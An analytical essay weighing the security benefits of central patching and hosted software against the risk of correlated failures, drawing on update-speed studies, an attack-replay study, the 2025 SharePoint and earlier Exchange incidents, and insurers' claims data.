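The worry about putting everyone on the same software is older than the cloud. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. An attack that works on one Windows computer will probably work on millions of others, and each infected machine can help to spread it. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, quotes them as saying that "the goal must be to break the monoculture", a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer's employer, the security company @stake, dismissed him over the report, saying that it had not approved the release.

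Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the report unsatisfactory. Geer restated the case in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), which the journal printed as one side of a debate partly about whether software monocultures exist at all. Two computers with the same operating system may have different versions, settings and programs, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

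Uniformity also has advantages. In their review of the research, August, Niculescu and Shin note that one system is cheaper to learn, configure and maintain than several. Uniformity should also make patching easier, since an IT department with three operating systems has three sets of patches to test.

Diversity lowers the average damage only if a large platform is more likely to be attacked than a small one, as in the model of hosted software, or if worms spread faster through a larger population. Suppose neither is true, and each platform has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that takes down every machine on it. Splitting the machines evenly between two platforms then makes such a disaster about twice as likely and half as large, so the average damage stays the same. Diversity can even make things worse for a firm that needs both platforms, because a failure of either one will stop its work.

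Software can gain some diversity without customers switching suppliers. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to hinder viruses and worms, and Geer took this as a "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling helps because an attack that relies on a piece of code being at a certain place in memory will fail on a machine that keeps it somewhere else. It does not protect against a faulty update, which reaches every copy of the program.

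### Ten failures a year, in two different ways

If 1,000 firms patch their own systems and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure per year, an average of 10 fail per year. Years with more than 20 failures occur less than twice in a thousand years. If the 1,000 firms instead all depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance per year of a failure that stops all of them, the average is still 10 per year, but all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

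The standard deviation measures how far a typical year differs from the average. It is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, for the independent firms, and 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, for those that share a supplier.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If any two firms' failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance in the number of failures among *n* firms, each with a failure chance of *p*, is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. Firms that look independent may therefore share considerable risk if they all use the same security program or cloud region.

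The spread matters because the damage from 1,000 simultaneous failures may be more than 1,000 times the damage from one. If every hospital's computers fail at once, ambulances can't take patients to another hospital, as they could if only one had failed, and there aren't enough technicians to help every hospital.

Suppose central patching cuts each firm's yearly chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.2%. Among 1,000 firms, this prevents 8 break-ins a year, but central patching also exposes all of them to one shared failure. How likely can the shared failure be before central patching does more harm than good?

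- If it costs each firm as much as a break-in, the limit is 0.8% a year.
- If it costs a tenth as much, as a short outage might, the limit is 8% a year, or about once in 12 years.
- If it costs five times as much because help is scarce, the limit is 0.16% a year, or about once in 600 years.

So the answer depends on the cost and probability of a shared failure. Insurers have tried to estimate both, since such a failure could bring them thousands of claims at once.

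### Insurers' scenarios for a cloud outage

The most recent estimate, summarised in July 2026, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that classifies major cyber events, and the outage insurer Parametrix. A 24-hour failure of Amazon's cloud region in Dublin would cost UK companies about £1 billion in lost revenue, and the same failure in Northern Virginia would cost them about £650 million (Parametrix, 2026). Both figures count only companies that use the region directly, not their customers and suppliers, so the Centre's chief executive expects actual losses to be significantly higher. The 24-hour duration is an assumption, and the likelihood of such an outage was not estimated.

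*Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a survey of 93 security experts by CyberCube, a modelling firm, and Munich Re, which insures other insurers. The experts expected broad cloud outages to last hours or days, and thought outages of more than 72 hours were unlikely but possible. They put the cost of losing a company's most important cloud provider for one day at about 1% of its yearly revenue. That is more than three and a half days' revenue, so they evidently expected the costs to continue after the service came back.

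The experts also thought that diversifying across several cloud providers was not effective, because a company could not realistically move its services from one to another during an outage. They preferred to spread important systems over several regions of the same provider. This would help if a data centre in Dublin lost power, but not if the provider sent the same faulty change to all its regions.

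Estimates for longer outages are much larger. Guy Carpenter's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a joint study with CyberCube, examined 23 disaster scenarios for the US cyber insurance industry. A long outage at a leading cloud provider was among the five costliest, at $14.3 billion. That figure covers insurers' losses, so it is not comparable with the British estimate of lost revenue, much of which companies may have to bear themselves.

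Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, later compared three commercial models of worldwide cyber losses. It ran them on data on 1.8 million policies, according to Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023). Carrier Management (2023) reports that the models' estimates ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50-year loss. The highest estimate is about twice the lowest for the rarer event, but more than four times the lowest for the more common one. One would hope for closer agreement on more common events, since there should be more experience of them.

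These totals cover all kinds of cyber disaster. Malicious software produced the largest 1-in-200-year losses, ahead of scenarios such as cloud disruption. The two risks can overlap, because attackers can spread malicious software through a supplier's update system. In CyberCube's (2026) stress exercise for insurers in May 2026, the opening scenario was ransomware that reached manufacturers through a compromised software update.

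The estimates have also changed a lot. A later edition of the Guy Carpenter study raised the estimated 1-in-200-year loss to as much as $46 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*. In a commentary on the comparison, the cyber insurer Coalition noted that some models' results changed by −55% to +35% when details such as a customer's name or industry were missing. It concluded that modellers do not agree on what a realistic extreme event looks like.

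Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, published a scenario with much larger losses, totaling $3.5 trillion across the global economy over five years. The scenario is a cyberattack on a major payments system, so the figure does not estimate the cost of a cloud outage.

The models are most useful for estimating the size of the loss from a specified failure. A modeller can count the companies in a cloud region and estimate what a day offline would cost them. The probability of a failure is much harder to estimate, because a "1-in-200-year" cloud failure comes from a simulation of an industry that is only about 20 years old. Suppose that no leading provider had suffered a week-long general outage in those 20 years. By the usual statistical standard, that record would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 14%, but also with one of 0.1%. In the example where a shared failure costs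 each firm a tenth as much as a break-in, central patching is a bad choice at 14% and an excellent one at 0.1%.

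## Measurements of how fast updates spread

Central patching prevents attacks only if fixes reach machines sooner than customers would have installed them. Researchers usually measure how fast fixes spread by counting how many machines run each version of a program each day after a release.

The best-known comparison is of web browsers. In June 2008, researchers from ETH Zurich, Google and IBM estimated that 637 million people were using a browser that was out of date or lacked patches, according to Google's *Are you using the latest web browser?* (2008). Firefox did best, but never had more than 83.3% of its users on a fully patched current version. Internet Explorer peaked at 47.6%. Chrome came out that September with an updater that worked without asking the user, and two of the researchers then tested whether it did better.

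Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four browsers using Google's web server logs. When a browser requests a page, it sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that normally gives its name and version. They counted each browser once a day and followed new releases for 21 days. The table shows the best result for each browser among its recent releases.

| Browser | How it updated in early 2009 | Users on the new version after 21 days |
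|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checked every five hours and installed silently; users could not turn this off | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded the update, then asked the user to accept it with one click | 85% |
| Safari | Prompted the user through Apple's system updater | 53% |
| Opera | Checked weekly, then sent the user to a website to reinstall the browser | 24% |

Duebendorfer worked at Google and the ranking favours Google's product, which is a reason for caution, but a gap between 97% and 24% is hard to attribute to bias. The browsers also differed in more than their updaters, which is a bigger problem. Chrome had left its test phase only a few months earlier, so all its users had recently chosen a new browser and were probably keener than most on new software. The percentages also cover only people on the same major version, so somebody still using Firefox 2 did not lower Firefox 3's percentage.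 Internet Explorer is missing because its user-agent string gives only the major version.

Two Safari releases offer a fairer comparison because both used the same updater. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1 reached only 33%. Duebendorfer and Frei attribute the drop to Apple's new requirement that users install recent operating-system patches before updating the browser. If they are right, this requirement kept a fifth of Safari's users from getting the new version within three weeks.

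For the first five days after a release, a larger share of Firefox users than Chrome users had the new version, probably because Firefox asked users to restart. Chrome at that time installed the new version without telling users, and some had still not restarted the browser three weeks later. Since exploit code for the React flaw was public after about 30 hours, Firefox's early lead may have mattered more than Chrome's higher share on day 21.

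### The last tenth of machines

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa and colleagues, 2015), a later study, found much slower patching for Chrome. It tracked the patching of 1,593 flaws in ten programs on 8.4 million Windows computers with Symantec's security software between 2008 and 2012. Chrome typically took 15 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines, 246 days to patch 90% and 447 days to patch 95%.

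Both results can be right, because a browser that nobody opens sends no requests to Google and so never appears in Google's logs, but Symantec's software could still detect it on the disk. Nappa and colleagues give this as the main reason for the difference. For attacks through the web pages people visit, active users are the right group to count. But forgotten copies are still a risk, because an attacker can sometimes get one to run. Half of the computers had two copies of Adobe's Flash player, one in the browser and one inside another Adobe product, so a user could update the first and remain vulnerable through the second.

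Several programs switched to silent updates during the study, so the same data also allow a comparison within programs. Patches reached half of the machines in a median of 27 days for versions with silent updates, against 41 days for versions that users had to update themselves. The time fell from 158 days to 107 for Flash, from 97 to 62 for Adobe Reader and from 26 to 20 for Firefox. Silent versions were also more recent, so other improvements may have helped. Still, a reduction of about a third is probably a better estimate of the effect of silent updating than the gap between Chrome and Opera. Expert users patched even faster, with a median of 18 days on 369 computers that had tools security analysts use.

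For Windows itself, changing the default seems to have had a much larger effect. Nappa and colleagues cite a study of 300 million Windows Update users by Gkantsidis and colleagues. Fewer than 5% had all earlier patches before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, and 90% had them afterwards. About 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. These figures cover only computers that contacted the update service, and a computer that received a patch may still need a restart.

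Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues (2019) repeated the measurements for companies in *Mind Your Own Business*, again using Symantec's data. They had records from 28,000 companies for 2015 to 2017 and tracked 12 desktop programs and 112 server programs. The table compares the four programs that both studies covered.

| Program | Consumers: days to patch half | Consumers: days to patch 90% | Groups of flaws that reached 90% among consumers | Companies: days to patch half | Companies: days to patch 90% |
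|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% | 18 | 78 |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% | 25 | 161 |
| Thunderbird | 27 | 129 | 35% | 23 | 98 |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% | 78 | 234 |

The times for patches to reach 90% of machines can be misleading because they include only the cases in which a patch got that far. For Reader on consumers' machines, that was 13% of cases, so the apparent one-month gap between reaching half and reaching 90% leaves out most of them. Firefox and Thunderbird appear to reach 90% faster than Chrome for the same reason.

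Companies seem to patch faster than consumers, as Kotzias and colleagues conclude, but the company data are several years newer. The calculation for companies also leaves out machines that never installed the patch. If 15% of machines never install it, the share of all machines patched can never reach 90%, yet the calculation would still give a time for reaching 90%. For Chrome, it left out an average of 1.7 million machines, some only because they dropped out of the data. The real times for companies must therefore be longer than the table shows.

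Even so, companies took an average of 200 days to patch 90% of machines across the 12 desktop programs. Servers took 282 days to reach 90%, although half were patched within 56 days, compared with 67 days for desktop programs. About 1.5 million of the 17.9 million vulnerable servers received no upgrade in two and a half years. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that server programs are slower because they lack automatic updates. Without automatic updates, attentive administrators would patch their servers within weeks and other servers would be neglected, which fits these figures.

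Patching speed varied much more between companies than between industries. Among companies with at least 1,000 machines, the ten fastest patched 90% of their machines in under 10 days, while the slowest took an average of 500 days. Industry averages ranged only from 133 to 210 days.

Very few companies appeared to have turned automatic updates off. Kotzias and colleagues found only two where more than three-quarters of the machines were unusually slow to update Chrome. This is hard to reconcile with Di Tizio and colleagues' remark that switching updates off is not uncommon on company networks. The test may have missed some cases, because it could only detect companies much slower than the rest. But if the updater was on nearly everywhere, most of Chrome's 78-day delay must have had other causes, such as browsers left open for weeks and laptops left unused for months.

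The sample probably overstates how fast companies patch. Every company in it had bought security software and agreed to share its data, and companies that buy no such software are unlikely to patch faster.

### Devices that cannot update

Some machines stay vulnerable because the manufacturer no longer makes updates for them. Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *Who's left behind?*, tried to separate these from machines whose owners had not installed available updates. They used the logs of Akamai, a company that delivers web content for others, and sampled about one request in 4,000 between April 2016 and January 2020. They worked out the versions of about 35,000 applications from the user-agent strings.

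For 79% of the versions tracked in the study, that version or a newer one eventually accounted for 90% of requests. Half of these took at least 145 days to reach that level. Some of the remaining 21% may have come out too late in the study to reach 90%. One release of Chrome for Android passed 50% in 8 days, but it took 81 days to pass 75% and 423 to pass 90%, even counting newer versions.

Update speed varied widely by platform. On the PlayStation 4 games console, 65% of applications reached 90% within a day. The console is close to hosted software because it downloads updates while nobody is using it, and many online games work only with the latest version. The typical iPhone application took 4 days to reach 75%, compared with 38 days on Android, although both systems offered automatic updates. Applications on Apple's desktop computers were the slowest, and Rula and colleagues think this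 is because users had to agree to each download.

On 1 January 2020, 76% of requests from iPhones and iPads came from devices running version 13 of Apple's operating system, the latest at the time. 12.8% came from devices that could have run it but did not, and 11.2% came from devices too old to run it. A better updater might have reached the devices that could run version 13, but it could not have updated the older ones to it.

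The problem was worse on Android. Rula and colleagues found that 42.7% of requests from Samsung's Galaxy Note phones came from devices that supported neither of the two latest versions of Android. An old version of Android is not necessarily unpatched, since manufacturers can issue security fixes for it separately. But applications were further out of date on older operating systems. In Nigeria, 63% of Android requests came from software more than 100 days behind, compared with 24% in the United States and 17% in Germany. Rula and colleagues suspect that cheap phones with outdated versions of Android partly explain the difference between countries.

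Companies also keep using machines after support ends. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014, yet Kotzias and colleagues found 466,000 computers running it in 2017, at 43% of the companies in their data. More than 500 of the companies were banks. Vendors can reduce the number of unsupported machines by supporting old products for longer, but delivering updates faster does not help once a vendor has stopped producing them.

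Another limitation is that Akamai's figures count requests rather than devices. A phone that streams video all day sends far more requests than one used only for occasional calls, so the figures give more weight to heavily used devices, which are probably newer as well.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Chrome still rolls out updates gradually. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced on 20 October that Chrome 156, with 353 security fixes, would reach users over the following "days/weeks". Google may restrict the details of a flaw until a majority of users have the fix. Almost half of the browsers could still be unpatched when the details come out, and attackers may already have read the fix in the public source code.

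Outside researchers have published detailed figures on two kinds of software that customers run themselves. In *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, Kumar (2026) studied a payment network built on Bitcoin. Its operators keep their own money in the computers they run, called nodes, so they have a strong reason to patch. The nodes announce which features they support but not their software version, so Kumar matched the feature lists to the source code of each release.

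Half of the nodes running LND, one of the network's main programs, upgraded within 88 days of a release, and 76% within a year. The median upgrade time was 135 days for the quarter of nodes that handled the least money and 75 days for the quarter that handled the most. Of the 12 security warnings whose effect Kumar could test, only one led to noticeably faster upgrades. Two months after LND's developers disclosed a batch of flaws in August 2026, 71% of the nodes that had been vulnerable still ran an affected version.

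Operators upgraded LND much more often just after distribution platforms released new versions. Many operators get their software through a platform such as Umbrel, which packages it and decides when to offer a new version to all its users. Since June 2025, 17% of LND upgrades have happened in the 48 hours after such releases. Those periods make up only 4.4% of the time, so operators upgraded at about four times the average rate. Some would have upgraded then anyway, because platforms tend to offer a version while it is still new. But the three largest waves of upgrades all came about a day after Umbrel released a new version, and it seems unlikely that so many operators picked the same day by chance.

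Kumar also shows that the measured speed of updates depends heavily on which nodes are counted. One managed fleet had up to 1,781 small nodes that upgraded together. Treating these as independent operators would have cut the measured time for one version to reach half of the nodes from 79 days to 45. Including nodes that had gone offline would have made updates look slower, raising the share of nodes on old versions from 12.5% to 42.3%.

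Ollama, a program for running AI language models on one's own computer, is a more extreme example. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 for Ollama servers that strangers could reach. After a fix for one flaw was released, the share of servers with older versions fell from 61% to 41% in two months, which looks like fast patching.

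Xu and colleagues followed individual internet addresses for five flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses had moved to a fixed version, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Even among the addresses that stayed online, at most about 8% upgraded. The overall share of servers running fixed versions rose mainly because new servers arrived with newer versions.

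Xu and colleagues tracked addresses, however, and a patched server may not keep its address. If a cloud operator patches by replacing the server, as Amazon's teams do, the new one may have a different address, and the study would have recorded one departure and one arrival instead of a patch. The true rate of patching was probably higher than their figures suggest, but their data can't show by how much. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date with a version older than the fix, which added to the number of outdated addresses.

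Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations. These companies do not maintain Ollama for their customers, but they could help with nearly half of the problem by warning customers or offering safer default settings.

The evidence on hotpatches comes from Microsoft itself. According to Tulip, the four companies that reported reaching 90% coverage in half the time had 30,000 to 70,000 devices each and had not changed their update policies. More than 10 million devices were receiving hotpatches by March 2026, so the four companies had at most 2.8% of them.

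Microsoft chose the companies, and there was no comparison group that kept the old method. The result is still plausible. If a company used to need eight days to reach 90%, removing a four-day wait for restarts would halve the time. A company that delays patches for a month to test them would gain much less. The figure also excludes the last 10% of machines, which is 3,000 to 7,000 in each company.

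### Faster updates and fewer breaches

The measurements indicate that automatic delivery shortens the wait for updates on most machines, though a minority often update much later. They do not show how many breaches automatic delivery prevents, which depends on when attackers strike, which flaws they use and what else protects the machine.

Which of two updaters protects more machines can depend on when an attack comes. Suppose one updater reaches 60% of machines on the first day but only 85% after three weeks, while another reaches 30% and then 97%. On the second day, about 40% of machines are still vulnerable under the first updater and 70% under the second. After three weeks, those shares are 15% and 3%. A study that reported only the share updated by day 21 would make the second updater look better, even if most attacks came in the first week.

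Attacks came early in the data Nappa and colleagues collected. For 54 flaws with a known exploit, they estimated the share of machines still vulnerable when the exploit first appeared in their records. The median was 86%, and the real figure was probably higher, since attackers may have had the exploit before anyone recorded it. Most of the ten programs relied on manual updates for much of the study, so fully automatic updating might have left fewer machines vulnerable. But cutting the time to patch the last few machines from 246 days to 78 would not have stopped an attack in the first week.

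Nappa and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers exploit only about 15% of known flaws. Patching the rest sooner prevents no break-ins, although nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. A vulnerable machine may also be safe because its antivirus program blocks the attack or because an attacker cannot reach it.

Kotzias and colleagues come closest to linking patching with harm. They found that the companies slowest to patch encountered more malicious software than the fastest, and they take this as evidence that prompt patching significantly reduces such encounters. But a company that patches 90% of its machines in ten days probably also filters its email, limits what staff can install and replaces old computers. Any of these could explain the difference, and a company can encounter a malicious file without suffering a breach.

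## Attack records: hosted services compared with customer-run software

Di Tizio and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and changed only when an imaginary customer installed its updates, rather than comparing companies that patch quickly with those that patch slowly.

### Replaying real attacks

The researchers gathered public reports on more than 350 hacking campaigns that 86 groups ran between 2008 and 2020. These groups are *advanced persistent threats*, a loose term for skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over a long time. Many work for governments, and some are criminals after money. For each campaign, the researchers recorded when it took place, how the attackers got in and which flaws they used.

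They then replayed the campaigns against five Windows programs: Microsoft Office, Oracle's Java, and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air. The imaginary customer follows a fixed rule, such as installing every update one month after its release. The release dates show which version this customer would have had during each attack. If that version contained the flaw, the attack counts as a success.

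A customer who installed every update immediately would still have been compromised by 22% of the attacks (95% confidence interval 14% to 33%), because those attacks came before an update was available. The width of the interval implies that the estimate is based on only about 70 attacks, presumably because most of the 350 campaigns did not exploit a flaw in any of the five programs.

Waiting one month multiplied the odds of a break-in by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these ratios are larger than the corresponding increases in probability. From a starting probability of 22%, a one-month delay raised the probability to about 58%, which is about 2.6 times as high, and a three-month delay raised it to about 72%.

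The imprecise dates of the attacks are a bigger problem. *Are Software Updates Useless against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023), a column about the study, explains that almost all the reports give only the month. If an attack and the update against it fall in the same month, nobody can tell which came first. The 22% figure is based on the assumption that the update always did. If the attack always came first, immediate updating fails 58% of the time.

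That is the same as the figure for waiting a month, because a customer who updates immediately but loses every tie is compromised by all attacks up to the end of the release month, and so is a customer who updates a month later and wins every tie. If the ties were split evenly, immediate updating would fail about 40% of the time, and waiting a month would raise the odds of failure by a factor of between two and three.

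Delay still does harm under any reasonable assumption. But monthly dates are too coarse to measure the effect of a delay of a few days, which a vendor planning a staged rollout would most want to know.

Di Tizio and colleagues also tested a strategy of installing only updates that fix publicly known flaws. It required 44 of about 357 updates, or 12%, and worked about as well as installing all of them after the same delay. Because the delay was the same, the result does not mean that selective patching is as good as immediate patching. The study also included so few attacks that it could have missed a moderate difference, since the confidence intervals of two strategies would have overlapped even if their failure rates were ten percentage points apart.

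Selective patching also requires someone to notice which updates matter, and vendors do not always make this easy. Massacci and Di Tizio cite a WhatsApp update that closed a critical flaw the spyware company NSO Group was already using, for which WhatsApp's release note listed the ability to see stickers in full size.

Massacci and Di Tizio argue that updating at once is unrealistic for companies that test updates first, that a company that has to wait anyway may as well skip most updates, and that vendors should be liable for flaws in their software. More than half of the attack campaigns used no software flaw and relied mostly on deceptive messages to get in. But 77% of the campaigns that did use flaws used at least one that was already in the public database, which suggests that patching could prevent many attacks.

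*Updates, Threats, and Risk Management*, a reply in the same magazine, argues that the column could encourage dangerous decisions. Attackers who get in by deception may still use a flaw later to gain more control, and a patch can stop them then. The reply also disputes the claim that testing must take months, citing Ikea, which tested a patch for Shellshock, a severe flaw, and installed it on 3,500 servers in under three hours. Ikea had an accurate inventory, automated tools and a standard setup for all its applications, which many slow organisations lack.

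The reply is less convincing when it disputes the study's starting point, that companies take over 200 days to update 90% of their machines. It cites estimates of 60 to 150 days, but those two to five months are still well within the one to seven months that the study covered.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how many of these attackers' campaigns faster patching would block. If half of all campaigns depend on a flaw, the five programs are typical, and ties are split evenly, removing a one-month delay would block about one campaign in ten, and removing a three-month delay would block at least one in six. The benefit could be larger if patches also stop later steps of an attack, or smaller if attackers who find one flaw closed try another, which a replay of past attacks cannot show.

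### The same product in two forms

The replay covers only programs on customers' own computers. The closest thing to an experiment on hosting is a product that comes in both hosted and customer-run versions. One example is SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Customers can run SharePoint Server themselves or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts.

In July 2025 attackers broke into SharePoint servers using a flaw that let them run their own code without logging in. Eye Security, the Dutch company that discovered the attacks, examined 27,000 servers between 18 and 23 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*, the company found 396 compromised systems, about 1.5% of the total, belonging to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries. Government bodies made up 30% of the cases. The US agency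 in charge of nuclear weapons was among the reported victims.

According to Microsoft's advisory, as summarised by Krebs on Security (2025), CVE-2025-53770 did not affect SharePoint Online. DIVD, a Dutch group that scanned for victims and warned them, also limits the problem to on-premises servers in its case file, *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025). Outsiders cannot inspect Microsoft's servers, so they presumably rely on Microsoft's word for this.

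It would be natural to conclude that the hosted customers escaped because Microsoft patched faster than customers do. The order of events does not support this:

- **May:** Researchers demonstrated an attack that combined two SharePoint flaws at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition.
- **7 July:** The earliest attacks that Microsoft later found took place, according to SecurityWeek's *ToolShell Attacks Hit 400+ SharePoint Servers, US Government Victims Named*.
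- **8 July:** Microsoft released patches for the two flaws, but they were incomplete.
- **17 July:** Widespread attacks began, according to ESET (2025), a security company.
- **20 July:** Microsoft released an emergency update for some versions of SharePoint Server. Customers with the 2016 version still had to wait.
- **22 July:** By this date, Microsoft had patched the remaining flaws.

A customer who installed the 8 July patches the same day could still be hacked ten days later, because attackers had found a way around the patches. SecurityWeek reports that attackers also got around the temporary protections Microsoft suggested. The safest option was to disconnect the server from the internet.

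The attackers stole cryptographic keys from the servers they entered, and these keys could let them back in even after the customer installed the complete patch. Those customers therefore also had to replace the keys.

Fast patching started to matter once complete fixes were available. By then the attack was part of Metasploit, a free toolkit, so even unskilled attackers could use it on unpatched servers. Eye Security's count ends on 23 July, so it mostly covers the period when no customer could have patched in time. Infosecurity Magazine noted that many commentators expected the number of victims to grow.

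So why did SharePoint Online escape? There are at least three possible explanations, and the public accounts do not settle which is right:

- Its code may differ from the on-premises version and never have contained the flaw. In that case the hosted customers were partly lucky, since another flaw could just as easily exist only in the hosted version.
- It may have contained the flaw, but Microsoft's network may have blocked the route to it.
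- Microsoft may have fixed its own servers properly before the attacks, perhaps after the competition in May.

Only the third would be evidence of faster patching. The second would still favour hosting, because one expert team would have protected all customers at once, as Cloudflare did with its edge rule for React.

The attackers' choice of targets also complicates the comparison. Eye Security thought they had picked organisations of strategic or intelligence value instead of attacking every vulnerable server. Government agencies often run SharePoint themselves to keep control of their documents, so the on-premises group probably contained more of the organisations these attackers wanted. About 9% of the cases were at companies that sell hosted software, whose customers may have thought they were no longer exposed to on-premises risks.

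In 2021, attackers used a set of four flaws called ProxyLogon to target Exchange, Microsoft's email server, before a patch was available. Coalition, a cyber insurer, says Microsoft already knew about the flaws but needed time to write and test the patch. The hosted version of Exchange was not affected. When Coalition scanned its customers' systems and sent warnings, some customers discovered that attackers had already broken in.

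Exchange customers again had a long wait for a patch in 2022. Microsoft disclosed a flaw known as ProxyNotShell on 30 September and released the patch on 8 November, 39 days later. Customers were also slow to install available patches. In September 2022, Coalition still described unpatched Exchange servers as a persistent risk, particularly at small businesses.

These cases suggest that hosting can protect customers when patching quickly cannot. But they are not a fair sample, because they are well known only because so many on-premises servers were compromised. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in its hosted service before anyone attacks it, there are no victims to report. Attackers also breach hosted services, and a few famous attacks cannot show whether hosted services or customer-run software is safer on average.

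### Insurance claims

Insurers can compare averages because they know which products their customers use and which customers later make a claim. At-Bay, a US insurer of small and medium-sized businesses, has published several rankings of email products. The table combines the first, from Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, with the second, from At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024). Both rankings exclude customers who had added a separate email security product.

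| Email product | Claims frequency, mid-2018 to May 2022 | Claims frequency, 2021 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace (hosted) | 0.070% | 0.053% |
| Microsoft 365 (hosted) | 0.140% | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange (on-premises) | 0.189% | 0.180% |

In At-Bay's first ranking, Exchange customers made claims 35% more often than Microsoft 365 customers. In the second, the gap was only 7%, perhaps partly because At-Bay changed what it counted. The first ranking included break-ins to the Exchange server over the network, even if no malicious email was involved. The second counted only claims in which the attack began with an email. That would exclude server break-ins like ProxyLogon, which central patching is supposed to prevent, so the second ranking is a poor test of central patching.

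The number of claims is also small. If the percentages are yearly rates, the 55,000 policy-years in the second ranking would have produced only about 64 email claims across all products. At-Bay calls the differences between products statistically significant. That may be true of Google's lead, but a gap of 7% could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the two hosted products is much larger. Microsoft 365 customers made claims twice as often as Google customers in the first ranking and three times as often in the second. Both companies host their customers' email, so hosting cannot explain this difference. Tyra suggests that attackers may prefer Microsoft 365 because more companies use it, especially large and lucrative ones. At-Bay's second report adds that Google turns on more protections by default.

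Most email claims also have little to do with patching. Financial fraud accounted for 61% of them in 2023 and 72% in the first half of 2024. In a typical case, a criminal persuades a company to send an expected payment to the wrong account. Criminals had broken into a mailbox in 63% of fraud cases, but in about half of those the mailbox belonged to a supplier or other business partner, so the victim's choice of email product could not have protected it.

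Coalition found a much bigger difference, reporting in 2022 that organisations with on-premises Exchange were 118.6% more likely to make a claim than those with Exchange Online. The figure appears to cover claims of every kind, so it would include break-ins that At-Bay's second ranking left out. It would also include claims unrelated to email from companies with old equipment and few IT staff, which are more likely to have kept their own Exchange server and to have other weaknesses.

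This selection effect is the main problem with all the insurers' comparisons. Tyra adjusted for company size, industry and location, but not for how well customers had configured their systems. At-Bay says that many Exchange customers ran old versions that Microsoft no longer supported. At-Bay's customers took about ten weeks on average to patch severe flaws after it warned them, so slow patching is a plausible cause of some claims. But its effect cannot be distinguished in these data from that of the other problems of a neglected system. Following the same companies before and after they moved to hosted email would be more informative, although a company might well improve its other defences at the same time.

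Coalition (2023) also reported that customers with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those using products the vendor no longer supported were three times as likely. If patching alone explained these figures, running abandoned software would be far more dangerous than patching late. That is plausible, since a flaw in abandoned software may never be fixed, but the same selection effect applies here.

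The insurers have an interest in the results. At-Bay and Coalition both sell security services alongside insurance, and they pay less in claims when customers move to safer products. In *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange*, written for Coalition, Andersen (2025) urged businesses to leave on-premises Exchange before Microsoft ended support for the 2016 and 2019 versions that October. Google, whose product came first in At-Bay's ranking, hosts a copy of the report on its website.

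Still, an insurer has a reason to get the comparison right, because it loses money if it charges risky customers too little and loses business if it charges safe ones too much. At-Bay used its findings to set its prices. In October 2022, its estimated premium for a company with 200 employees was $32,997 with Exchange, 30% more than the $25,324 with Microsoft 365. This shows that At-Bay believed its own numbers, but not that moving a given company to hosted email would cut that company's risk by the same amount.

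Virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff reach a company's internal systems from outside, may now be a better place than email to look for the effect of patching. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) found that email started 52% of cyber claims in 2025 but none of the ransomware claims, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand money. VPNs were the way in for 73% of ransomware claims, and many of them run on devices that customers have to maintain themselves. The average ransomware claim cost $508,000, compared with $109,000 for claims that began with an email.

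At-Bay recommends replacing on-premises VPNs with a hosted service, partly because the provider patches it centrally. In At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, businesses with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as businesses with no detectable VPN, and those with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. This is weak evidence for hosted services because the group with no detectable VPN may include businesses with no remote access at all, as well as businesses that use a hosted alternative.

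Not all the VPN break-ins were due to missing patches. More than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 involved one criminal group, Akira, which mainly attacked companies with SonicWall devices. In one Akira attack that At-Bay describes, the intruders used stolen VPN credentials, which would probably have worked on a fully patched device too.

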